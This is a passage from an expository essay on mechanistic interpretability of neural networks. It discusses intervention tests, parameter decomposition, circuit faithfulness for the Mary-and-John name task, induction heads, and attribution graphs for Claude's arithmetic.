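The second and third assumptions matter most. If every input leaves a layer in a different state, the state identifies the input. An unrestricted map can then look up the value that any variable of any algorithm would have on that input. After a swap, the map can supply activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer. The map itself may therefore perform most of the calculation that the algorithm describes.

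Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily a computer could learn such maps. In one task, a network received four short lists of numbers and had to decide whether the first two matched each other if and only if the last two did. With linear maps, the fit between the network and an algorithm that first checks each pair was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With more complex maps, the fit was almost perfect in every layer, which removed a possible clue to where the network stores the results of those checks. The most complex maps predicted the effects of over 80 per cent of swaps even in networks with random weights.

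They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on the task with Mary and John. Only the two largest learned to do it. Yet complex maps could align all the models with an algorithm that first finds the name that appears twice, and the fit was perfect in untrained models. A model that can't perform a task has no mechanism for performing it, so the alignments in the models that failed can't have revealed one.

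The result has limits. One algorithm for the matching task copied the first list, and no map predicted much more than half of the swaps for it. A perfect map should exist, but the trained maps were apparently not powerful enough to represent it. The maps for the Pythia models worked on new sentences with familiar names, but did badly on names that had not appeared in training. Requiring an alignment to work on new examples can therefore exclude some bad ones, depending on how different those examples are from the training examples.

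### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that linear maps can also pass the test for bad reasons, so the obvious response of allowing only linear maps is not enough. This can happen whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough into two groups and another can switch the output. A linear map can join the two directions even if the network never uses them together.

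They demonstrated this with a rule that no English speaker follows: men take singular verbs and women take plural ones. In the model Pythia-1B, they found a unit that seemed to carry out the rule. Patching it from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made a plural verb more likely. The model has information about gender and about the number of a verb, but learning English would not require it to connect them. The rule is absurd, so the unit is clearly not a real part of the model.

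The second case is more worrying because the rule is sensible. A published benchmark had suggested that Llama 3.1 8B might use a carry when it adds two-digit numbers. Searches that could only rotate the activations had failed to find it. A slightly more flexible linear map succeeded, and patching the unit it found changed the tens digit as expected. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions that contained this unit, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. They admit that other parts of the model might have compensated, but they could also use the same information about the carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which gave them another reason for doubt.

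In both cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that switched the output. When the researchers repeated the analysis for ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could point the same way. Unlike the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found, these units do not require a part that is disconnected from the output. For example, the model may rely on the information about gender to produce a pronoun.

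### What interventions assume about units

The result of an intervention test therefore means little unless researchers first restrict which units count. If they allow only single neurons, they will miss signals that several neurons share, but if they allow every reversible map, almost any algorithm will pass. Linear maps lie between these extremes, though the arithmetic example suggests that they may still be too permissive.

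Researchers have some reasons, independent of the test itself, for preferring linear maps. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily use information that a weighted sum can recover. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) finds a similar assumption in neuroscience, where researchers commonly use linear regression to match brain recordings to a model. It reports that researchers had found a variable with a causal role and a non-linear form in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, but not yet in any pretrained large language model. But researchers will mostly find linear representations if those are mainly what they look for.

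Results from models at different stages of training also offer some support for linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter, Minder and colleagues studied, the fit of linear maps improved roughly in step with the model's performance on the task, while complex maps fitted well from the start. The researchers found this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes did better than the model itself, which is a sign that they too can learn part of the task.

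Interventions can still help find parts, but a good result is evidence for a combination of an algorithm, an alignment and an assumption about what units can be like. Researchers can test this combination further by using new examples, repeating the search in an untrained network, and removing the unit as well as patching it. The supposed carry in Llama passed the patching test but failed the removal test, so relying on either test alone would be a mistake.

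### Defining parts by what researchers can remove

Parameter decomposition uses removal to decide what the units are, where each unit is a piece of a network's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe a new version of the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and apply it to a small language model. They start from the idea that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. If a mechanism is idle on a given input, removing its weights should not change the network's output.

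They divide each table of weights W into a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v and u is a list of numbers. A piece multiplies the incoming activations by the numbers in v, adds the results, and outputs the total times u. Suppose v is (1, −1) and u is (2, 0). If the incoming activations are 3 and 1, the total is 2 and the piece outputs (4, 0). If they are both 2, the total is 0 and we could remove the piece without changing anything. There can be more pieces than rows or columns in the table, which lets the method separate mechanisms that use overlapping directions.

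Bushnaq and colleagues want the pieces to meet four criteria, and they train them with a loss that has five terms.

| Criterion | What it requires | Terms in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the weights | The pieces add up to the original weights | The size of whatever the pieces leave out |
| Minimal | Each input needs as few pieces as possible | The total importance of the pieces on each input |
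| Mechanistically faithful | The needed pieces give the right output, whichever others are present | Errors after random removals, and errors after removals chosen to do the most damage |
| Simple | Each piece does as little as possible | An extra charge for pieces that many inputs need |

An auxiliary network estimates each piece's importance on each input as a value g between 0 and 1. The researchers multiply the piece by a number between g and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays as it is, and one with an importance of 0 can be kept, removed or scaled to anything in between. The output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers pick some at random and search for others that make the error as large as possible.

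Requiring the output to stay the same whichever unimportant pieces are removed is stricter than requiring it only when all of them are removed together. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3, so both must count as important. The same requirement discourages the splitting that affects sparse autoencoders, in which several specialised pieces replace one general piece. If the method marked only one of the specialised pieces as important at a time, switching the others back on would make the output too large.

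The penalty for frequent use has the opposite effect and favours separating unrelated functions. It multiplies the number of inputs that require a piece by the base-2 logarithm of one more than that number. Before averaging, the penalty is about 1,530 for one piece that 200 inputs require, and about 1,332 in total for two pieces that each serve a different 100 of those inputs. If all 200 inputs required both pieces, the total would rise to about 3,060, so this term favours a split only when the pieces serve different inputs.

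Two earlier versions of parameter decomposition appeared in 2025. Bushnaq and colleagues report that such methods can recover known mechanisms in toy networks, including ones that span several neurons, attention heads or layers, and ones that use directions in superposition. In a small transformer trained on an artificial task, one of the earlier versions also identified induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen.

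### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million weights. They divided 24 of its weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use by the end of training. At each position in a text, the model needed an average of 205 pieces, about 2 per cent of those in use.

They measured how well different selections of pieces predicted the next word. The last column below shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

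| Pieces present | Loss | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The drop from 82 to 12 per cent shows that the pieces the method marks as unimportant together contribute something. Still, the results compare well with the only other figure Bushnaq and colleagues could find. When researchers replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features, the result was equivalent to a model with 10 per cent of the training. The comparison is rough because the two models differ so much and may not have learned equally efficiently from their training.

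Bushnaq and colleagues made a closer comparison with transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a layer using a few features at a time. They trained transcoders on the same model and used them to replace the same layers. With each method's standard training, the pieces from their method gave better predictions than transcoders with the same number of active units, under three ways of counting those units. This advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on the same goal, although their method performed better when the test differed from the training.

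The clearest difference was in how the number of units in use grew. When the researchers allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in regular use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (by a different count from the one above), whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the features of transcoders trained to imitate one layer at a time, but only after the researchers ignored cases where a piece's importance was below 0.1.

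Many pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads. One pair, for example, helped the model attend to the previous word through more than one head. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that heads in GPT-2 carry information jointly, and it suggests that mechanisms do not follow the boundaries engineers drew between heads.

### Are these pieces real parts?

Bushnaq and colleagues call pieces that meet all the criteria "strong candidates" for a network's true mechanisms. They add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. The toy results are good evidence that the method can find the right parts when such parts exist, but they do not show that a language model has them.

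Training selected the pieces for their ability to survive removal tests, so their passing such tests is less impressive than it would be for units found another way. Removals more damaging than those in training are a better test. Bushnaq and colleagues used a computer to search step by step for the most damaging removals, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. The difference was 0.83 after 20 steps and 1.35 after 40, but 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Setting all the decomposed weights to zero gives a difference of about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance would not be desirable, but without an agreed standard it is hard to say whether these results count against the pieces.

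One of Craver's criteria for a real part is that it can be used to change something else, and training did not select for this directly. Bushnaq and colleagues used their understanding of some of the pieces to edit the model's weights for predicting emoticons, and its behaviour changed as they intended. They present this single edit as a proof of concept. It would be more convincing alongside many others, including some that researchers predicted would fail.

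The steady number of pieces is also encouraging, since it suggests that the number depends more on the model than on dictionary size. But two runs could each use 7,000 pieces and divide the weights differently. A more direct test would be to match pieces across runs with different random seeds, as researchers have done with autoencoder features.

The criteria exclude some of the arbitrary divisions that worried Franklin-Hall. Dividing a language model into four blocks of layers would do badly on minimality, because every input needs all four blocks. Her quarter-neurons would fail for the same reason, since a neuron can't pass on a signal without all of its quarters.

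However, the method has trouble with mechanisms that are always in use. If a network uses two mechanisms on every input, removing either one will always do damage, so removal alone can't show where one ends and the other begins. The boundary then depends on how the researchers define simplicity. They require each piece to have a single v and a single u, which may break up a larger mechanism, and they say they are not confident that their measure of simplicity is the best one. They also saw signs that some pieces were doing two unrelated jobs, one when the total from v was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

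## How studies of trained models fix what they explain

Researchers who remove a unit from a network need something to measure before and after. A language model does many things, so they must first choose a phenomenon to explain, and they have done this in three main ways.

| Where the explanandum comes from | Typical question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A task and a score | How does the model solve problems of this kind? | Naming the person who received something |
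| A unit | What does this respond to? | A dictionary feature for base64 text |
| One output | Why did the model give this answer here? | "95" after "36+59=" |

Sharkey and colleagues associate questions about a model's single decisions with an older line of interpretability research. They say that mechanistic interpretability arose from the broader question of how a model solves a whole class of problems. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability now ask about single decisions too.

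### A choice between two names

The task with Mary and John has probably had more attention than any other in this field. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called it indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the person who receives something. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and stopped each sentence just before the recipient's name. A typical prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

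GPT-2 Small assigns a number, called a logit, to every possible next word and converts these logits into probabilities. The score for a sentence is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. If Mary's logit is 15.56 and John's is 12, the score is 3.56, which was also the average over 100,000 sentences. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the score gives the ratio of the two probabilities, here about 35 to 1. If Mary's probability is 49 per cent, John's is about 1.4 per cent.

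The other half of the probability goes to words such as "the" or "them", which the score ignores. A model that gave Mary 4.9 per cent and John 0.14 per cent would also score about 3.56, although it would rarely output either name. GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80 per cent for the same model, presumably because a correct answer there had to be more probable than every other word. A study that uses the score is therefore explaining why the model favours Mary over John, which is a different explanandum from why it outputs "Mary".

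Wang and colleagues traced the choice to 26 attention heads. Some detect that John's name has already appeared, others pass that information on, and a third group copies the other name to the output. In their summary, the circuit lists the names in the sentence, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the remaining one.

To test the circuit, they replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages from sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. These averages preserve whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. The test therefore further narrowed what was being explained to which name the model chooses, given that it is about to produce one. The circuit alone scored 3.10, which is 87 per cent of the full model's score.

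Wang and colleagues did not treat this figure as enough. A simpler circuit that left out several kinds of head was about as faithful. When they removed all the main heads that copy names, the score fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads copied the names instead. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing the worst set they found made the two scores differ by 3.09, nearly the circuit's whole score.

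### Changing the test changes the task

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit's faithfulness in several other reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit made of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. Scores were lower when the replacement activations came from a single altered sentence rather than an average, and when Miller and colleagues ablated at every word rather than only at the positions the circuit left out. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero. The version closest to the original hypothesis gave a median well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's did.

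A circuit can match the full model on average without matching it on most sentences, so even the order of the arithmetic affects the result. Suppose the model scores 6 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit scores 4.5 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.75 / 3.25, or 85 per cent. Working out the percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5. In the real data, the percentages for the middle half of the sentences were spread over as much as 50 points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. These outliers occur when the full model rates the two names almost equally likely, because its score, the divisor, is then close to zero.

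Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose weights came from a human-written program, so its mechanism was already known. At each character in a text, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x", so "xax" gives 1, then 1/2, then 2/3. One connection contributes only the position of each character. Replacing its activation with the one from another text doesn't change the output, because the third character is third in every text, but replacing it with zero removes the position information and makes the output wrong.

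An earlier comparison had counted this connection as part of the true circuit, so three automatic search methods that missed it seemed to do badly. Those methods swapped activations between texts or approximated the effect of swapping them. Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on connections and judged them against the circuit that matters under swapping. All three then recovered that circuit perfectly.

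Neither version of the circuit is wrong. The connection is a component if the phenomenon includes working out positions, and otherwise a background condition. Similarly, researchers should replace activations with zero to study how GPT-2 comes to produce a name at all, and with averages to study how it selects between two names. An explanation of "Mary rather than John, given that a name comes next" is definite. Problems arise when researchers compare circuits for "the task" without noticing that they used different ablations.

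### A second Mary

If the model follows the rule of discarding repeated names, it should have no basis for choosing between two names that both occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the increase. The model did worse, as the rule suggested, but still got most sentences right.

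Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such sentences. They added "Mary was happy" after the first clause, and in a third version they also added "Mary sat on a bench". The scores are average differences between the two names, measured as before.

| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
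|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain, and Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. The original templates repeated only John's name, so the circuit included connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary". The ablation cut off everything outside the circuit, so those heads could detect only John's repetition, which in effect gave the circuit the answer.

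When Nainani and colleagues restored the connections from the later mentions of Mary, the circuit did worse on the task but matched the model more closely. Its 26 heads stayed the same, while its connections increased from 110 to 120 for two mentions and 130 for three. The researchers conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This fairly describes the heads, but the original rule no longer suffices, because it doesn't determine which of two repeated names to suppress. One early head seems to help by attending mostly to whichever name came first, and both the model and the circuit did better when that name was Mary.

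So the list of parts held up better than the account of what they do. Several rules give the same answer on sentences in which only one name is repeated, so testing on such sentences could not have shown which rule the circuit follows.

### One task or several

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that the original 15 templates already contained more than one phenomenon. It traces a separate circuit for each sentence, starting from the heads that affect the answer and working backwards. For each head, the method finds a small set of signals from earlier parts of the model whose removal would stop the head attending to a particular word. Each signal is one earlier part's output along one direction, so two circuits can differ even when they use the same heads.

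When the circuits were grouped by how many signals they shared, those in GPT-2 Small separated cleanly according to whether the recipient's name came first or second. The wording of the template made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed more groups, which corresponded to the template's wording.

The two groups in GPT-2 use the same head to copy the answer, but it receives different information in each. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark Kelly as the second item in a pair, and the copying head uses that mark. When the recipient comes first, the head can't do this, and the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Miller and colleagues had already found that the original circuit, whose 87 per cent faithfulness was an average over both orders, was more faithful when the recipient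 came second.

The findings of Franco and colleagues and of Nainani and colleagues are compatible, because GPT-2 has one circuit that it reuses if the units are heads, and at least two circuits if the units are signals. Whether the task is one phenomenon or two is a separate question, and Colaço would want evidence of a difference in behaviour before splitting the task in two. There is some evidence, since GPT-2 does better with Mary's name first when both names are repeated, though the task was not first defined with such sentences.

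The grouping is better evidence than the descriptions of the signals. A language model wrote the descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. By their statistical test, the descriptions fitted better than chance for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2, but for only 31 per cent in the larger Gemma 2 model. They also traced only sentences that the model got right.

The same pattern appeared across languages. In a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The circuits had largely the same heads, but some of the signals differed. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.88 for two measures of relatedness, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

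*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from a different task, subject-verb agreement. GPT-2 Small used different circuits for different templates. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, the paper concludes that a complete circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal". This doesn't quite follow, because the model might still use only a few circuits across all those templates. Franco and colleagues' 15 templates produced two main groups in GPT-2.

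Some of the variation between circuits comes from researchers' choices. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates the effect of a limited sample of sentences from the effect of the chosen ablation or setting. A larger sample reduces only the sampling effect. If circuits still differ between templates with plenty of data and a fixed ablation, the task is a good candidate for splitting.

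### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers studying in-context learning used one name for two different scores. If "Harry" comes up again in a text that has already mentioned "Harry Potter", an induction head attends to the earlier "Potter" and makes that word more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified these heads in large models by this copying behaviour, because analysing the weights was too complicated. It then argued that the same heads play a major role in in-context learning generally.

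"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" uses "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later words in a text better than earlier ones. The paper measures this by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. If the loss falls from 4.0 to 3.5, for instance, what the model read in between has lowered its loss by 0.5. Many other researchers use the term for learning a task from a few examples. A model given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:" should answer "slow", and its score is the proportion of such prompts it gets right.

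A part of a model can matter a lot to one score and little to the other. In a long news story, copying a surname that has already appeared lowers the loss on later words, but copying can't produce "slow" in the prompt about opposites, because that word has not appeared. Conversely, a head that detects that the examples are pairs of opposites may contribute nothing in a news story.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for the attention heads that most affected the model's output on prompts with examples. In GPT-J, these heads attended most strongly to the answer in each example, roughly as an induction head would. But several did not behave like induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. Researchers call the heads found in this search function vector heads because their combined outputs carry information about which task the examples illustrate.

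Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in a range of models, including Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The two kinds were distinct but correlated, so a researcher who removes the strongest induction heads may also remove function vector heads and wrongly attribute their effect to the induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that learning from examples depends mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models, and that many of these heads were induction heads earlier in training.

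This result tests a different claim from the one Olsson and colleagues made, so it does not refute theirs. Induction heads could contribute a lot to the fall in loss and only a little to learning from examples. The change in training adds a third possibility, that induction heads help learning from examples develop even where they contribute little to the finished mechanism. The fall in loss is also so broad that it may have no single mechanism. Anything that makes later words easier to predict contributes to it, including the topic, the style and the names of the characters.

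### What a list of features explains

Researchers first identified induction heads as a kind of unit, then looked for the behaviour they explain. The same is true of most dictionary features. When someone trains a sparse autoencoder and labels its features, they are explaining each feature's own activity. The label "base64" describes which inputs make the feature active, and someone who traces the weights can also explain why those inputs do so. Neither the label nor the tracing explains anything the model outputs.

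*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the project of finding out what a model represents, for example whether it represents anything about the user, from that of finding out which neurons or directions represent it. A complete list of what is represented and where could still leave open what the model does with those representations. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that models encode linguistic properties they don't need for the task they were trained on, and that a unit's selectivity can be a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it.

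A correct label can even suggest the wrong role. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes induction heads, which would be listed by their general function of helping the model repeat whatever followed a word's earlier appearance. After the second "John" in the example, that would mean predicting whatever followed the first. But in this circuit their output signals that John's name has been repeated and where it first appeared, and later heads use this to avoid predicting "John". The label alone would not lead anyone to expect induction heads in a mechanism for naming Mary.

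A list of features is useful once someone has chosen a behaviour, because it supplies candidates to test. Williams and colleagues point out that the search for a mechanism typically begins by characterising a phenomenon, and they recommend studying unexpected behaviour, edge cases and patterns of breakdown. The sentences with a second Mary, for example, changed the account of the circuit more than any closer study of its heads on the original sentences could have.

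Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true decomposition and suggest judging decompositions by how well they serve a purpose, such as prediction or control. That would explain why researchers with different aims prefer dictionaries of different sizes. It is less helpful for explaining why two autoencoders that differ only in their random seeds learn different features, since the same researchers trained both for the same purpose.

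Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a more recent method that describes a model's whole activations in ordinary text, instead of describing individual features, on the grounds that the output of sparse autoencoders and similar tools is itself hard to interpret. The text is easier to read than a list of features, but it still describes what an activation represents.

### Tracing one answer

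The third approach starts from a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from the words of a prompt to the model's next word. They applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model.

They first trained a transcoder whose features each take input from one layer of neurons and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. They then replaced the neurons with these features to get a replacement model. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. It predicted the same next word as the original only half the time on a varied set of prompts that the original got right without being very confident.

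A stand-in that is wrong half the time is not much use for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the output of a layer of neurons, they add the difference back as an error term. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so that each head attends to the same words as in the original model. The corrected version then gives exactly the original output. Because the error terms make up any shortfall, the outputs would match however bad the features were, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

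The graph shows how much each active feature contributes to later ones. Suppose a feature for saying "95" receives input from two others. One has an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 1.5, so it contributes 3. The other has an activation of 0.5 and a connection strength of 2, so it contributes 1. If an error term also contributes 1, the total is 5, and a fifth of it is unexplained. Nothing in the graph leads into an error term, so it is like a question mark in a mechanism sketch, except that the graph also shows how large the gap is.

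Small gaps compound along a path. If a fifth of the input is missing at each of two steps, only 64 per cent of the influence can be traced back to the start. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues give as representative, features and words accounted for about 80 per cent of the inputs that mattered, but only 61 per cent of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt. The researchers then remove the less important parts to make the graphs readable. With their usual settings, this cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

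What remains is still too complicated to read, so Ameisen and colleagues sort features into groups by hand. In one prompt, the model has to complete the abbreviation of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters for this task, so the researchers treat the three features as one unit. In an essay about cameras, the differences might matter, and the grouping would then be wrong.

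Mechanists should be comfortable with this, since what counts as part of a mechanism has always depended on the phenomenon being explained. But it gives researchers a lot of freedom, because they group features after seeing the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic procedure that could replace their judgement. Their group for the basketball player Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Including it may be right, since it is active on his name and may contribute to the answer, but someone working only from a list of labels would not have picked it.

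### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best worked example is the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with 95. The graph contains several parallel paths. One uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Others use the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate a total of around 92. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model seems to combine the rough estimate with the exact last digit, somewhat as the modular addition networks combine several circles, instead of carrying a 1, as children learn to do at school.

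Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activations of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the path for final digits but left the paths for size mostly intact, as the graph predicted. The model then answered 98, which ends in the right digit for 9 + 9. But reversing the features for the 9 produced 91, whereas 6 + 6 would end in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the paths are separate than it gives for any detailed account of what happens inside them.

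They can also explain why the model needs an intermediate step for pairs of digits. A feature adds up its inputs and is active only if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature responded to every pair of numbers that add up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals for those two pairs come from the same four inputs as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4:

total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

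If both totals on the left are above zero, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to a pair that adds up to 4 or 6. The model therefore can't go straight from the two numbers to their sum. It first needs features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9. This argument doesn't depend on which features a particular training run found, and it also applies to neurons, so it is better supported than most of the graph.

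The addition example also shows how much specifying a behaviour helps in making sense of a list of features. Ameisen and colleagues tried to work out how features are connected in general, without choosing a prompt. Some of the strong connections they found were between features that are never active together, so those connections have no effect on what the model does. But when they kept only the features active on additions of numbers below 100, most of the connections made sense, and the pattern from 36 + 59 reappeared across the 10,000 possible sums.

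### How often the graphs help

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, based on a copy that may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two by changing features in each. The effects were quite similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. One feature's influence on another in the graph predicted reasonably well what happened when they removed the first feature from the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

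The copy can also be organised more simply than the original. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with separate features for each layer showed a path of seven steps, all features for Copenhagen. The usual version reduced these to features in the first layer, which is easier to read. But the version with the longer path also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the simpler graph omits part of the mechanism even though it gives the right answer.

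Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method in case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is a judgement by the people who built the method, and "satisfying" has no agreed measure. The published examples are mostly successes, but a reader should expect the method to fail more often than not on a new prompt.

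Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the approach, in work introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Franco and colleagues use the original model's weights and activations instead of a replacement model. Their method explains why each attention head attends to the words it does, whereas Ameisen and colleagues hold those attention patterns fixed.

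Franco and colleagues tried the method on a prompt from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In Haiku, the earlier study had found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. In Gemma 2, a much smaller model, Franco and colleagues found that a layer of neurons adds a signal at the word "is", which leads an attention head to look for places associated with Dallas. The head then moves "Austin" to the end of the sentence. They do not describe a separate step for Texas. The models may work differently, but the methods also leave out different things. Franco and colleagues don't trace what causes a layer of neurons to produce its signal, so a step through Texas could be hidden there.

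Even choosing a single output on a single prompt therefore doesn't fully settle what is to be explained. We can ask why the model produced "Austin" given where the heads attended, or why the heads attended there. Both questions are about the same word, but their answers involve different parts of the model.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has proposed another standard for choosing targets. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes organising his team's work around proxy tasks, which stand in for important safety problems and let researchers check whether a method works. Failure is easier to recognise on such a task than in a graph judged by whether someone finds it satisfying. But this approach also returns to using a task and a score, so researchers would again have to find out what the score doesn't measure, as they did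 with the half of GPT-2's probability that went to neither Mary nor John.

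## Whether interpretability research yields mechanistic explanations

Philosophers and researchers in the field disagree about whether interpretability research produces mechanistic explanations. Much of the disagreement is about how settled a network's parts have to be. Some think it is enough to look for parts the way biologists do. Others want a definition of a feature first, or doubt that a network has one correct list of parts.

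### Methods from the life sciences

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study a sufficiently complex AI system as they would an organism, by looking for patterns, dividing what the system does into simpler functions, assigning those functions to parts, and testing the assignments by experiment. Researchers don't need to know the parts beforehand. Kästner and Crook count any structure that serves a specific function as a functional component, even if it matches nothing that engineers specified.

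The main example from Olah's team is the curve detectors in InceptionV1. The team grouped neurons in the first five layers into families by what they responded to, then traced connections back from the curve detectors to the input. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but the team could describe it in a few sentences. Simple edge detectors feed into detectors for lines and rough curves, which feed into the curve detectors.

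The team also considered whether the neurons detected particular curved objects rather than curves in general. Tests with artificial images counted against this, because the neurons responded to curves of any colour, filled in or not. When one researcher set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the description, its curve detectors behaved much like the originals. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning that a false description would probably have failed it.

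The rebuilt network shows that the described algorithm is enough to produce the responses. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm, because different circuits can produce the same responses, as they did in the tiny XOR networks. But the team had also derived the description from the original weights, so the description was more than a how-possibly account. The case was also easy because single neurons already worked well as units.

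Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), agrees that the mechanistic approach suits neural networks and gives the example of a sparse autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained on a one-layer language model. A human judge found the autoencoder's features much easier to interpret than neurons, and changing the number of features in its dictionary adjusted the level of detail.

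Later findings weaken this example. Autoencoders also find readable features in networks with random weights, and a larger dictionary can distort general features as well as add detail. Researchers can therefore follow the life sciences' methods properly and still end up with units that are not components. Bechtel and Richardson presented decomposition and localisation as heuristics that can fail, so researchers who use them are looking for mechanisms but have not necessarily found any.

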